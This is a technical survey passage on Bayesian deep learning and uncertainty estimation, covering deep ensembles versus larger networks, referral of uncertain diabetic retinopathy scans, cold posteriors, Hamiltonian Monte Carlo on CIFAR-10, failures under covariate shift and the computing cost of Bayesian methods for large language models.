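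In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, Sheinkman and Wade found that size could matter even for networks with one hidden layer. On a synthetic curve, variational inference with ReLU units generally gave better uncertainty estimates than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which may not have explored the whole posterior. With 1,000 or more sigmoid units (which level off for large inputs), the variational predictions reverted to the prior regardless of the data, so a good result on a small network is weak evidence that the method will work on a large one.

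### Whether one larger network does the same

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one of its members, so Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size alone could explain its advantage. On CIFAR-10, they doubled the number of filters in each layer of the ordinary and dropout networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the narrow ones. The team took this as a sign that size did not explain the ensembles' good calibration.

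By contrast, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network could match an ensemble on a new test set. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one much wider network that had the same Brier score, 0.084, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Both scored 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the new one.

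To explain why this matters for uncertainty, Abe and colleagues used an identity about the Brier score. Let $f_m$ be the list of class probabilities from member $m$, $\bar f$ the average over the $M$ members, and $y$ the outcome as a list of zeros and a one. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\lVert f_m - y\rVert^2 \;-\; \lVert \bar f - y\rVert^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\lVert f_m - \bar f\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the gain from averaging, which is the members' mean Brier score minus the ensemble's. The right side is the variance of the members' predictions, which measures their disagreement. Suppose two members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. The averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18, so the gain is 0.08. Each member's prediction differs from the average by 0.2 on both classes, so the variance is 0.04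 + 0.04 = 0.08. Because the outcome $y$ does not appear on the right side, the gain would be the same if the other class were correct.

Disagreement among an ensemble's networks measures how much averaging their predictions will help, and averaging helped on much the same images as using a larger network did. On this evidence, disagreement may mean that a network is too small for an image, whereas the usual interpretation is that it has seen too little similar data. Collecting more data is the right response only if data is lacking. Abe and colleagues advised caution about reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

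They also tested whether disagreement between members reveals unfamiliar images. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but they were also individually less confident. When the researchers compared shifted and ordinary images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was almost identical, so it added little to what the members' own probabilities already showed. This weakens the clearest argument for comparing several networks, which is that they can contradict one another even when each is nearly certain. Such contradictions do happen, but in these tests they were hardly more common on shifted images than on ordinary images with the same average uncertainty.

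Finally, they plotted error on shifted data against error on ordinary data for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Single networks fell close to a straight line, so a network's ordinary error predicted its error under shift. Ensembles fell on almost the same line, so they outperformed their members on shifted data by about as much as their lower ordinary error would predict. The same was true of MC dropout and of ensembles that mixed different architectures.

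The two studies tested different things, though their results seem to conflict. Ovadia and colleagues widened a network by a fixed amount and measured whether it improved under shift. Abe and colleagues chose a single network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary data, then measured whether it also did so under shift. Both results can hold if doubling the filters was too small a change to match an ensemble of ten, since doubling them only roughly quadruples the number of weights, while the ensemble has ten times as many. Abe and colleagues matched performance rather than size, so their single network may have had more weights than the four small networks combined.

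The two studies also used different measures. In the earlier study, ensembles had their clearest advantage in expected calibration error under strong corruption. Abe and colleagues could not predict that error under shift from its value on ordinary data, even for single networks, so they used a related measure based on squared gaps. Their case is therefore weaker on calibration than on accuracy. All of their shifted images also belonged to classes the networks had learned, so the study does not show what a large single network would do with a letter when it has learned only digits, the test that had strongly favoured ensembles in 2016.

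*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) supports Abe and colleagues with a proof for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. If each member has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the data, an infinite ensemble is equivalent to a single infinitely wide model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), however, compared one large language model with several smaller ones that had the same total number of parameters and the same amount of data. It found that the smaller models become competitive as scale increases, and that their disagreement captures a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty. The choice between an ensemble and a larger network may therefore depend on scale.

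Abe and colleagues still regarded ensembles as a reliable way to improve on a single network, since training one network to match an ensemble can be difficult. But they found no benefit for uncertainty or robustness that only an ensemble could provide. A company that can afford five networks may therefore prefer to spend the money on one larger network.

### Weak baselines and small benchmarks

Some of the published evidence for newer Bayesian methods came from unfair comparisons. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) examined results on the small regression datasets that most papers used. Researchers had often trained their own method until it stopped improving, then compared it with published MC dropout results from networks trained for a fixed, shorter time. With equal training, MC dropout matched or beat methods that their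 inventors had reported to be better. Gal had an interest in this result as an inventor of MC dropout, but the flaw in the comparisons is real. Several years of apparent progress may have come partly from longer training.

The datasets were also unlike the problems the safety argument concerned. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) noted that the datasets had only 4 to 16 input variables, and that researchers usually tested networks with a single layer of 50 units on them. An earlier ranking from these datasets had put variational inference well ahead of MC dropout, but Filos and colleagues found the opposite on medical images. They warned that the small benchmark was leading researchers towards methods that do not scale.

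### Referring uncertain eye scans to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the eye. This screening suits the Bayesian proposal well because a doctor can review the photographs for which a model's predictions are uncertain.

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested this with MC dropout, a method developed by others. They trained on 35,126 graded photographs and tested on 53,576 others. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. For detecting moderate or worse disease, the AUC was 92.7% on all images. It rose to 94.7% on the remaining images when the program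 referred the most uncertain 20%, and to 95.6% when it referred 30%.

The confidence of the same network with dropout switched off was less useful for choosing which images to refer. In the harder task of detecting mild disease, it did worse than random selection when up to about 30% of the images were referred. Temperature scaling could not have fixed this, because it would not have changed how the images ranked by confidence. This is some of the best evidence that MC dropout offers more than a recalibrated ordinary network.

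The networks' uncertainty was less useful for recognising images that were not of retinas. Leibig and colleagues gave the networks 49,101 ordinary photographs from ImageNet. The uncertainty on these overlapped heavily with the uncertainty on real retinal images, many of which are hard to judge. A separate program, which learned to compress and reconstruct the network's internal features for retinal images, did better. It reconstructed the features of other photographs badly enough for the program to detect them. This method did not need a posterior over the diagnostic network's weights.

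Filos and colleagues added a shift between countries by training networks on scans from the United States and testing them on other US scans and on scans from India, which came from different patients and equipment. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses on all scans, and on the half that remained after each program had referred the other half.

| Method | US, no referral | US, half referred | India, no referral | India, half referred |
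|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Variational inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MC dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

The methods were about equally accurate without referral, so the differences after referral come mostly from which scans each method referred. All of the alternatives beat the ordinary network, including in India. On its own, this would be a strong result for Bayesian methods.

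A larger study by an overlapping team, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), did not reproduce that result. It used the same two sources of scans, but its networks were about ten times as large and it prepared the images differently. Referral improved the AUC on US scans for every method, but on Indian scans it lowered the AUC of most methods, in some cases substantially.

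| Method | US AUC, no referral | US, 70% referred | India AUC, no referral | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| MC dropout | 91.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Variational inference | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

Without referral, every network in the table did better on the Indian scans than on the American ones. But when MC dropout referred the 70% of scans with the highest uncertainty, its AUC on the rest was only 65.3%. A hospital that checked only the results without referral would have concluded that the program was safe to use in India. Among the single networks, only the one using variational inference improved with referral. That method had been the weakest of the four on the American scans and the weakest alternative in the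 earlier study.

The results look better when measured by accuracy. For the ensemble of three, accuracy on Indian scans rose from 87.5% to 92.4% when it referred half of them, although its AUC fell. The two measures can diverge when few diseased eyes remain. If a model keeps 95 healthy scans and 5 diseased ones and confidently classifies all 100 as healthy, it is right 95% of the time, but its scores may not separate the two groups at all. It would also miss the five patients screening is meant to find, because no doctor would see their scans.

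Band and colleagues also trained networks on scans with no worse than moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Referral worked in this test. MC dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the scans, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to reach the same accuracy. The other variational methods did worse than the ordinary network, and some of them missed severe disease with high confidence.

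Across these three studies, MC dropout was usually at or near the top on data like the training data. Under shift, the ranking depended on the kind of shift and the network, so a hospital would need labelled scans from its own patients to find out which method works for them. A large part of the promise of Bayesian uncertainty was that such labels would not be needed. Band and colleagues, whose team included Gal, wrote that existing Bayesian methods "fall short of this promise".

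### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

For networks trained from scratch, the 2019 ranking of methods has largely held. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the tests of Ovadia and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network. Deep ensembles were still the most accurate, the best calibrated and the best at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. MC dropout still improved on a single network, but under the strongest corruption its accuracy was only 58% and its calibration error was 25%.

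But ensembles no longer need full copies to do this well. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) built a more efficient ensemble by removing different parts of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. On corrupted ImageNet images, it averaged 56.5% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for a full ensemble and 54.2% for MC dropout. At the highest level of corruption, it was slightly ahead of the full ensemble. Temperature scaling can also help ensembles. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), three transformers together reached 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.7% for one, and temperature scaling then improved the ensemble's calibration further.

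The ranking changes when engineers start from a large pretrained network and adapt it to a new task, as most now do. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) explains that copies adapted from the same starting point tend to end up in the same region of low loss, so they make similar predictions and the ensemble loses much of the diversity that made it work. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that its own type of ensemble, which needs fewer computing resources, was substantially better calibrated than a deep ensemble in this setting. MC dropout was often less accurate than a single network.

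By contrast, pretraining has helped variational inference. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) centred the prior on the published weights of an existing network, so training only had to find a distribution near a solution that already worked. The method, which also used a new training objective, ran on an image model with 305 million weights and beat MC dropout, the Laplace approximation and a sampling method on error and uncertainty. Variational inference can now run on much larger networks than the ones it failed on in 2019, but it still uses an independent Gaussian for every weight and explores only the area around one solution.

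## 2020–2026: Doubts about the prior and the exact posterior

Until about 2020, researchers mostly blamed the poor warnings of Bayesian neural networks on crude approximations such as dropout and independent Gaussians, which implied that more accurate inference would solve the problem. But around the start of 2020, critics argued that the usual prior contains too little knowledge for even the exact posterior to be useful. Experiments from the same period also found that networks predicted better when researchers deliberately sharpened the posterior, contrary to Bayes' rule. In 2021 a team used 512 of Google's machine learning chips to get close to the exact posterior of a small image classifier. The resulting predictions beat a deep ensemble's on normal test images, but on damaged images they were no more accurate than a single ordinary network's.

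### Whether the prior favours functions that generalise

In late 2019 the researcher Carles Gelada wrote on Twitter that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. In a blog post, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gelada and Buckman then set out the argument in full. Take two functions that both label every training image correctly. One of them, $f^*$, is also right about new images, while the other, $f_{\text{bad}}$, is wrong about many of them. A large network can represent both. Earlier experiments had shown that networks can learn even random labels perfectly, so one can produce a bad function by adding wrongly labelled images to the training set. Both functions give the original training labels a probability of 1, so the likelihood cancels in Bayes' rule:

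$$\frac{p(f^* \mid D)}{p(f_{\text{bad}} \mid D)} = \frac{p(f^*)}{p(f_{\text{bad}})}.$$

If the prior gives the two functions similar probabilities, so does the posterior, however large the dataset is. Gelada and Buckman called such a prior "generalization-agnostic". The extreme case is a prior that gives every possible labelling of all images the same probability. After training on 1,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs, half of the labellings that fit those photographs label the next one a cat and half label it a dog. The predicted probability of a cat is therefore 50%, and it would be the same after a million photographs.

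They suspected that the standard Gaussian prior over weights gives similar probability to good and bad functions. It gives similar probability to nearby weight settings, and training a large network usually moves the weights only slightly from their starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong. They admitted that this part of the argument was speculation, and that Bayesian neural networks did seem to give reasonable uncertainty in practice. They suggested that this was because the approximations were nowhere near the true posterior. If so, more accurate inference would make the predictions worse.

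Wilson replied that the prior over functions matters, not the prior over weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which makes some functions far more likely than others even when the prior over its weights is a vague Gaussian. Wilson added that ordinary training does not avoid the problem, because it also relies on assumptions.

Wilson and Izmailov soon found experimental support for this. They drew random weights for a small convolutional network and compared the untrained network's outputs on pairs of handwritten digits. The outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits, so the prior already encoded similarity between images of the same digit. They also estimated the evidence $p(D)$, the probability that a network drawn from the prior would produce the observed labels. On CIFAR-10 this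 estimate fell as they randomized more of the labels. The prior therefore gave higher probability to the real labels than to the kind of corrupted labels that Gelada and Buckman had used to construct bad functions.

The argument about nearby weight settings also compares single points, whereas a Bayesian model average depends on how many settings produce each kind of function. A good and a bad setting may be equally probable, but if there are a thousand times as many good ones, they will dominate the average. Wilson and Izmailov argued that solutions that generalise well occupy much more of the weight space.

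This is a good answer to the claim that the prior contains no information about generalisation, but it does not show that the prior contains enough. A prior that favours good functions by two to one and a prior that favours them by a million to one would both pass these tests but give very different probabilities for an unfamiliar image. Gelada and Buckman had asked proponents for evidence that their priors were good, and a safety case needs that evidence for inputs unlike the training data.

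### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, began from the observation that nobody had publicised an industrial deployment of a Bayesian neural network. They then tested whether the posterior itself was at fault, by changing its temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{U(w)}{T}\right) = \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}, \qquad U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w).$$

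At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A posterior with $T$ below 1 is called cold. At $T = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the formula raises both the likelihood and the prior to the tenth power. For the likelihood, this is the same as counting every training example ten times. For a Gaussian prior, it divides the variance by ten. If one weight setting is twice as probable as another under the ordinary posterior, it is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as probable at $T = 0.1$. As $T$ approaches zero, all of the probability moves to the best-scoring setting, which is a point estimate. (Temperature scaling is a different operation, which leaves the weights alone.)

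Wenzel and colleagues drew weights from these distributions using a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that needs less computation. It also treats the weights as a ball rolling over a landscape, but it estimates the slope from small batches of data and adds friction and random kicks. The size of the kicks is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so at a low temperature the ball stays near the bottom of a valley.

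They tested a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For images, they averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At $T = 1$ this average was worse than a single network from ordinary training, although sampling took 1,500 passes through the data and ordinary training took 200. Below $T = 0.1$ accuracy and log-likelihood improved markedly, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average beat the single network. Lowering $T$ also improved the calibration error and the Brier score. For film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

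Earlier papers had used cold posteriors too. In one, a programming mistake set the temperature to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Researchers using variational inference often multiplied the penalty for departing from the prior by a fifth, a tenth or much less, which has a similar effect. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published deep network that performed well at $T = 1$. They asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the true posterior performed poorly.

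### Why cooling might help

An inaccurate sampler could have caused the effect, but Wenzel and colleagues found little sign of this. They generated artificial data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, so $T = 1$ had to be best on average. Their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on these data, and both did best at $T = 1$. On the real images, $T$ below 1 remained best at every batch size they tried.

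The prior was a more plausible cause of the cold posterior effect. A residual network with weights drawn from the standard Gaussian typically assigned nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training images to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption about photographs of ten kinds of object. The benefit of cooling also grew as networks became deeper or wider. But changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the effect. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2022) examined the weights of ordinarily trained networks to find better priors. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights were strongly correlated, and in fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than a Gaussian would predict. Priors with these features improved performance on several image datasets and reduced the cold posterior effect in some networks, so a poor prior can be part of the explanation.

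The evidence for data augmentation is stronger, at least for images. Augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image, makes the likelihood ambiguous because ten versions of one photograph are more evidence than one photograph but less than ten different ones. If the formula counts them as one, a colder posterior partly corrects the count. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reran the CIFAR-10 experiment using Wenzel and colleagues' code, with and without augmentation. They also tried two kinds of normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. Batch normalisation also complicates the likelihood, because it makes the output for one image depend on others in the batch, while filter normalisation avoids this problem. The loss in the table is the negative log-likelihood,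 so lower is better.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Loss at T = 1 | Loss at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the training data were augmented, but without augmentation it did harm whichever normalisation the network used. Augmentation was therefore the main cause of the benefit in this experiment. Practitioners still have little reason to return to $T = 1$, since the best result in the table combines augmentation with a cold posterior.

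Wenzel and colleagues did not use augmentation on film reviews, so it cannot explain their result there. But that result may not be reliable. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings at $T = 1$ and got an accuracy of 85.5% and a loss of 0.35, whereas the original paper reported 81% and 0.45.

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that curated labels were responsible. Benchmark images often enter a dataset only if several people agree on the label. If ten people each independently label an image "cat" with probability 0.9, all ten do so with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The correct likelihood for an agreed label is therefore the usual likelihood raised to the tenth power, which is what cooling to $T = 0.1$ produces. The proposal does not explain the sharper prior in Wenzel and colleagues' formula. It is also hard to reconcile with the table, because CIFAR-10's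 labels were equally curated with and without augmentation.

Wilson and Izmailov defended cold posteriors on more general grounds. They argued that every model of real data is wrong in some way, so it would be surprising if $T = 1$ were exactly the best setting, and that adjusting the temperature is an honest way to allow for this. They also argued that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues rejected this second argument. One difficulty is that class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.35 and almost zero when raised to the tenth power, so they no longer add up to 1. In Aitchison's account, the missing 0.65 is the chance that the labellers disagree and the image never enters the dataset. Without an explanation like this, the sharpened likelihood is not a probability distribution over labels.

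Whichever explanation is right, an engineer who tunes $T$ on held-out data is using that data instead of Bayes' rule to determine how uncertain the network should be. Temperature scaling does the same and has the same weakness under dataset shift.

### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues also measured what near-exact inference can achieve on the same kinds of network, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For the CIFAR-10 network, each draw of the weights required 70,248 small steps, and each step required a pass through the whole training set. They ran three chains of 290 draws each and discarded the first 50 draws of each, which left 720. This took over 60 million passes in total, about 120,000 times the 500 they used for ordinary training. One draw took about an hour on 512 chips. They wanted to find out how a true Bayesian neural network behaves and did not propose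 this as a practical method.

They used no augmentation for any method, used filter normalisation and kept $T = 1$. The table gives accuracy on normal test images and average accuracy across 16 kinds of image damage at all intensities. The last column shows how often each method chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the normal images. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself, this column compares one chain with the other two.

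| Method | Normal images | Damaged images | Agreement with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Cheaper sampler with small batches | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |

The results on normal images are the best evidence for the Bayesian approach. With plain Gaussian priors and no cooling, the average over the posterior beat both ordinary training and a large ensemble, which contradicts the idea that the exact posterior is useless. The method also had the best accuracy on film reviews, where $T = 1$ gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than every other temperature tested. The choice of prior mattered little there, since three priors of different shapes all gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.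 Individual draws from the posterior were often overconfident, but their average was well calibrated. For some test images, the probability of the correct class swung between almost 1 and almost 0 from one draw to the next.

The comparison is less favourable to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo once augmentation is allowed. Wenzel and colleagues' single ordinary network, trained with augmentation, reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 89.6% Izmailov and colleagues got from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Izmailov and colleagues used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images and a slightly different network. Still, flipping and shifting the images appears to have improved accuracy more than near-exact inference, which took 60 million passes.

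The exact posterior was also not especially good at recognising unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues measured the probability that the network was less confident about a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than about a CIFAR-10 image. This was 85.7% for photographs from CIFAR-100, compared with 85.3% for the ensemble, and 88.1% for house numbers, where the ensemble again scored 85.3%. A specialised detector that needs no posterior scored 99.1% on the house numbers by measuring how far a network's internal features are from those of the training classes.

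### Whether the chains covered the posterior

Nobody can prove that a sampler has found every important region of a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked their sampler with $\hat{R}$, a standard measure that compares the variance of all chains pooled with the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains cover the same range and larger if each stays in its own region. For the predicted probabilities, $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. Most values for the weights were also small, but some were very large, so the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space.

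In a forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues that this second result is the one that matters. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and simple functions, which generalise well, correspond to far more weight settings than complicated ones. A correct sampler must therefore spend more time in the large regions of weight space that simple functions occupy. Chains that jump quickly between large and small regions could agree on predictions and still spend too much time in the small ones. Bushnaq takes the network's poor generalisation as a sign that this happened, since correct Bayesian updating should generalise at least as well as ordinary training.

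The evidence does have a gap, but Bushnaq's inference from poor generalisation is weaker. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generalised better than ordinary training on normal test images and lost its advantage only on damaged ones. Bayesian updating need not beat ordinary training when the model is wrong. Some differences in weights between chains are also harmless, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. The failure on damaged images has an explanation that would apply even to a perfect sampler.

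### Weights that the data do not constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced Bayesian neural networks' poor accuracy under covariate shift to weights that do not affect the network's outputs on the training data. Covariate shift is dataset shift in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. The most striking case was pixelation, which makes images blocky. At the highest intensity, the 20-layer Bayesian network classified about 44% of images correctly, compared with about 69% for a single ordinary network, although the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate on undamaged images.

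The simplest example of the mechanism uses handwritten digits. In MNIST, many pixels near the edge of the image are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A unit in the first hidden layer computes

$$z = \max\Bigl(0,\; b + \sum_k x_k w_k\Bigr),$$

where $x_k$ is the value of pixel $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. If $x_k$ is always zero, $w_k$ never affects the output, so the likelihood is the same for every value of $w_k$. If the prior for $w_k$ is independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule then returns it unchanged:

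$$p(w_k \mid D) = p(w_k).$$

Every draw from the posterior therefore has a random value for this weight, which does no harm during training because the network multiplies it by zero.

Now suppose that a fault in the camera lights up 100 of these pixels to a value of 0.5, and that the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the team's own MNIST experiments. The variance added to the input of each hidden unit is

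$$100 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.25,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.5. All of the units in the layer receive such noise, and it is different for each draw of the weights. Averaging over many draws does not cancel it, because the units cut off negative values. A unit whose input would have been exactly zero now outputs about 0.2 on average.

Ordinary training with weight decay avoids this. The loss on the training data does not depend on $w_k$, so only the penalty on large weights affects it, shrinking it to zero. The faulty pixels then have no effect. Both methods use the same prior and data, but ordinary training takes the weight's most probable value, which is zero, while the Bayesian method averages over all values.

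The same problem arises when two neighbouring pixels always have the same value $x$. Their contribution is $(w_1 + w_2)x$, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. If noise then makes the two pixels differ, the network multiplies their difference by a random number. The paper proves that the same happens for any linear relation that holds throughout the training inputs, and extends the result to the small patches that convolutional layers process.

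This explanation predicts that random noise should do more harm than rotating or shifting an image, because noise breaks linear relations between pixels that rotation and shifting mostly preserve. In the experiments, Bayesian networks did badly on noise and were competitive on rotated, scaled and shifted digits. With fog or extra brightness, one small convolutional network was no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90% accuracy. In a more direct test, the researchers added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hardly affected the ordinary network but made the Bayesian one perform worse. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two performed similarly.

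The same mechanism can do harm when data are scarce, which is when people often recommend Bayesian methods. With 50 training digits, a fully connected Bayesian network was right 53.4% of the time, compared with 66.4% for an ordinary one. With 1,000 digits, the difference disappeared.

Izmailov and colleagues argued that good uncertainty estimates should reflect the fact that the damaged images were still easy to recognise. They rejected the defence that the Bayesian network is right to be uncertain because nothing in the training data shows whether a bright pixel in the corner matters. A defender could add that a system that hands over to a person when uncertain is at least cautious. But under the strongest pixelation and one type of noise, the small CIFAR-10 network had a worse log-likelihood and calibration error than a single ordinary network, so its extra uncertainty about those images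 was not an accurate warning.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary network with these weights near zero. MC dropout is also closely tied to ordinary training. Both methods did well in the earlier comparisons on damaged images, but Izmailov and colleagues suggested in their first paper that such success may be a sign of a poor approximation to the posterior. If so, the methods were useful under shift partly because they approximated the posterior poorly, and research that improved the approximation could have made them less safe.

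### Priors designed for the problem

Lowering the temperature, which brings the posterior closer to ordinary training, did not consistently remove the gap. It worked for one small network on noisy digits but made no significant difference on average in the companion paper's wider tests. Priors with more very small and very large weights than a Gaussian did not solve the problem either.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a prior for the first layer that uses the training inputs. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. The prior is

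$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the training images never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 0.0001, the prior standard deviation of a weight on a black pixel would be 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the noise in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The prior depends on the images but not on their labels, so it does not count the evidence in the labels twice.

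With this prior, a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 became much more robust and were often competitive with deep ensembles. On images with altered contrast, the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than a single ordinary network. For a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior alone made little difference, so the team added a second one that keeps the sum of the weights in each filter small. Brightening every pixel by an amount $c$ adds $c$ times that sum to the filter's output, so the output barely changes when the sum is near zero.

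A prior that protects against one kind of shift can be useless or harmful against another. In another test, Izmailov and colleagues marked the training digits with ten pixels that revealed the correct label, then removed the marks from the test images. The covariance prior lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because those pixels varied a lot in training and the prior therefore allowed them large weights. To choose a prior for a car's camera, an engineer would need some idea of how the road will differ from the training data, but researchers had hoped Bayesian uncertainty would help with differences nobody had foreseen.

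### The 2026 defence of simple priors

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that the standard Gaussian prior deserves a better reputation. They cite recent work suggesting that it usefully regularises networks with more weights than the data can determine, and several papers in which networks with simple priors achieve state-of-the-art results. They also attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification, rather than to a defect in the posterior. They are arguing for wider use of sampling methods, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the 2021 experiments support them on both points for familiar data.

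Sommer and Rügamer add that independent priors seem reasonable because ordinary training also starts with independent random weights and works well. The comparison fails for the weights on the black pixels, which caused the trouble under shift. Ordinary training starts these weights at random values, but weight decay shrinks them towards zero. Without weight decay they would keep their initial values, and the network would have the same weakness as a draw from the posterior. Exact inference keeps that randomness, because no amount of data in which those pixels stay black can remove it.

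## 2020–2026: The cost of Bayesian methods for large language models

Near-exact inference has never been practical for large language models. On CIFAR-10, one draw of the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took 70,248 passes through the training data. A language model is usually trained on most of its text about once, and that single pass takes most of the computation needed to make the model. A practical Bayesian method therefore has to add very little computation. Several now do, mostly by applying Bayes' rule to a small part of the model.

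### The arithmetic for 70 billion weights

The table assumes a language model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, and Bayesian methods that each average ten draws or ensemble members. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a pass through the network, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 140 billion in total.

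| Method | Numbers stored | Memory | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 1 |
| MC dropout | 70 billion | 140 GB | 10 |
| Independent Gaussian for every weight | 140 billion | 280 GB | 10 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 700 billion | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| One Gaussian with all correlations | About 5 × 10²¹ | About 10 billion TB | 10 |

The last row is the matrix that MacKay's method would need. Symmetry would halve it, which hardly helps.

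A company pays for training once but for prediction every time someone uses the model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as prediction, because computing gradients takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion weights. By this estimate, the model will have used as much computation for predictions as for training once it has processed 4.2 trillion tokens for its users.

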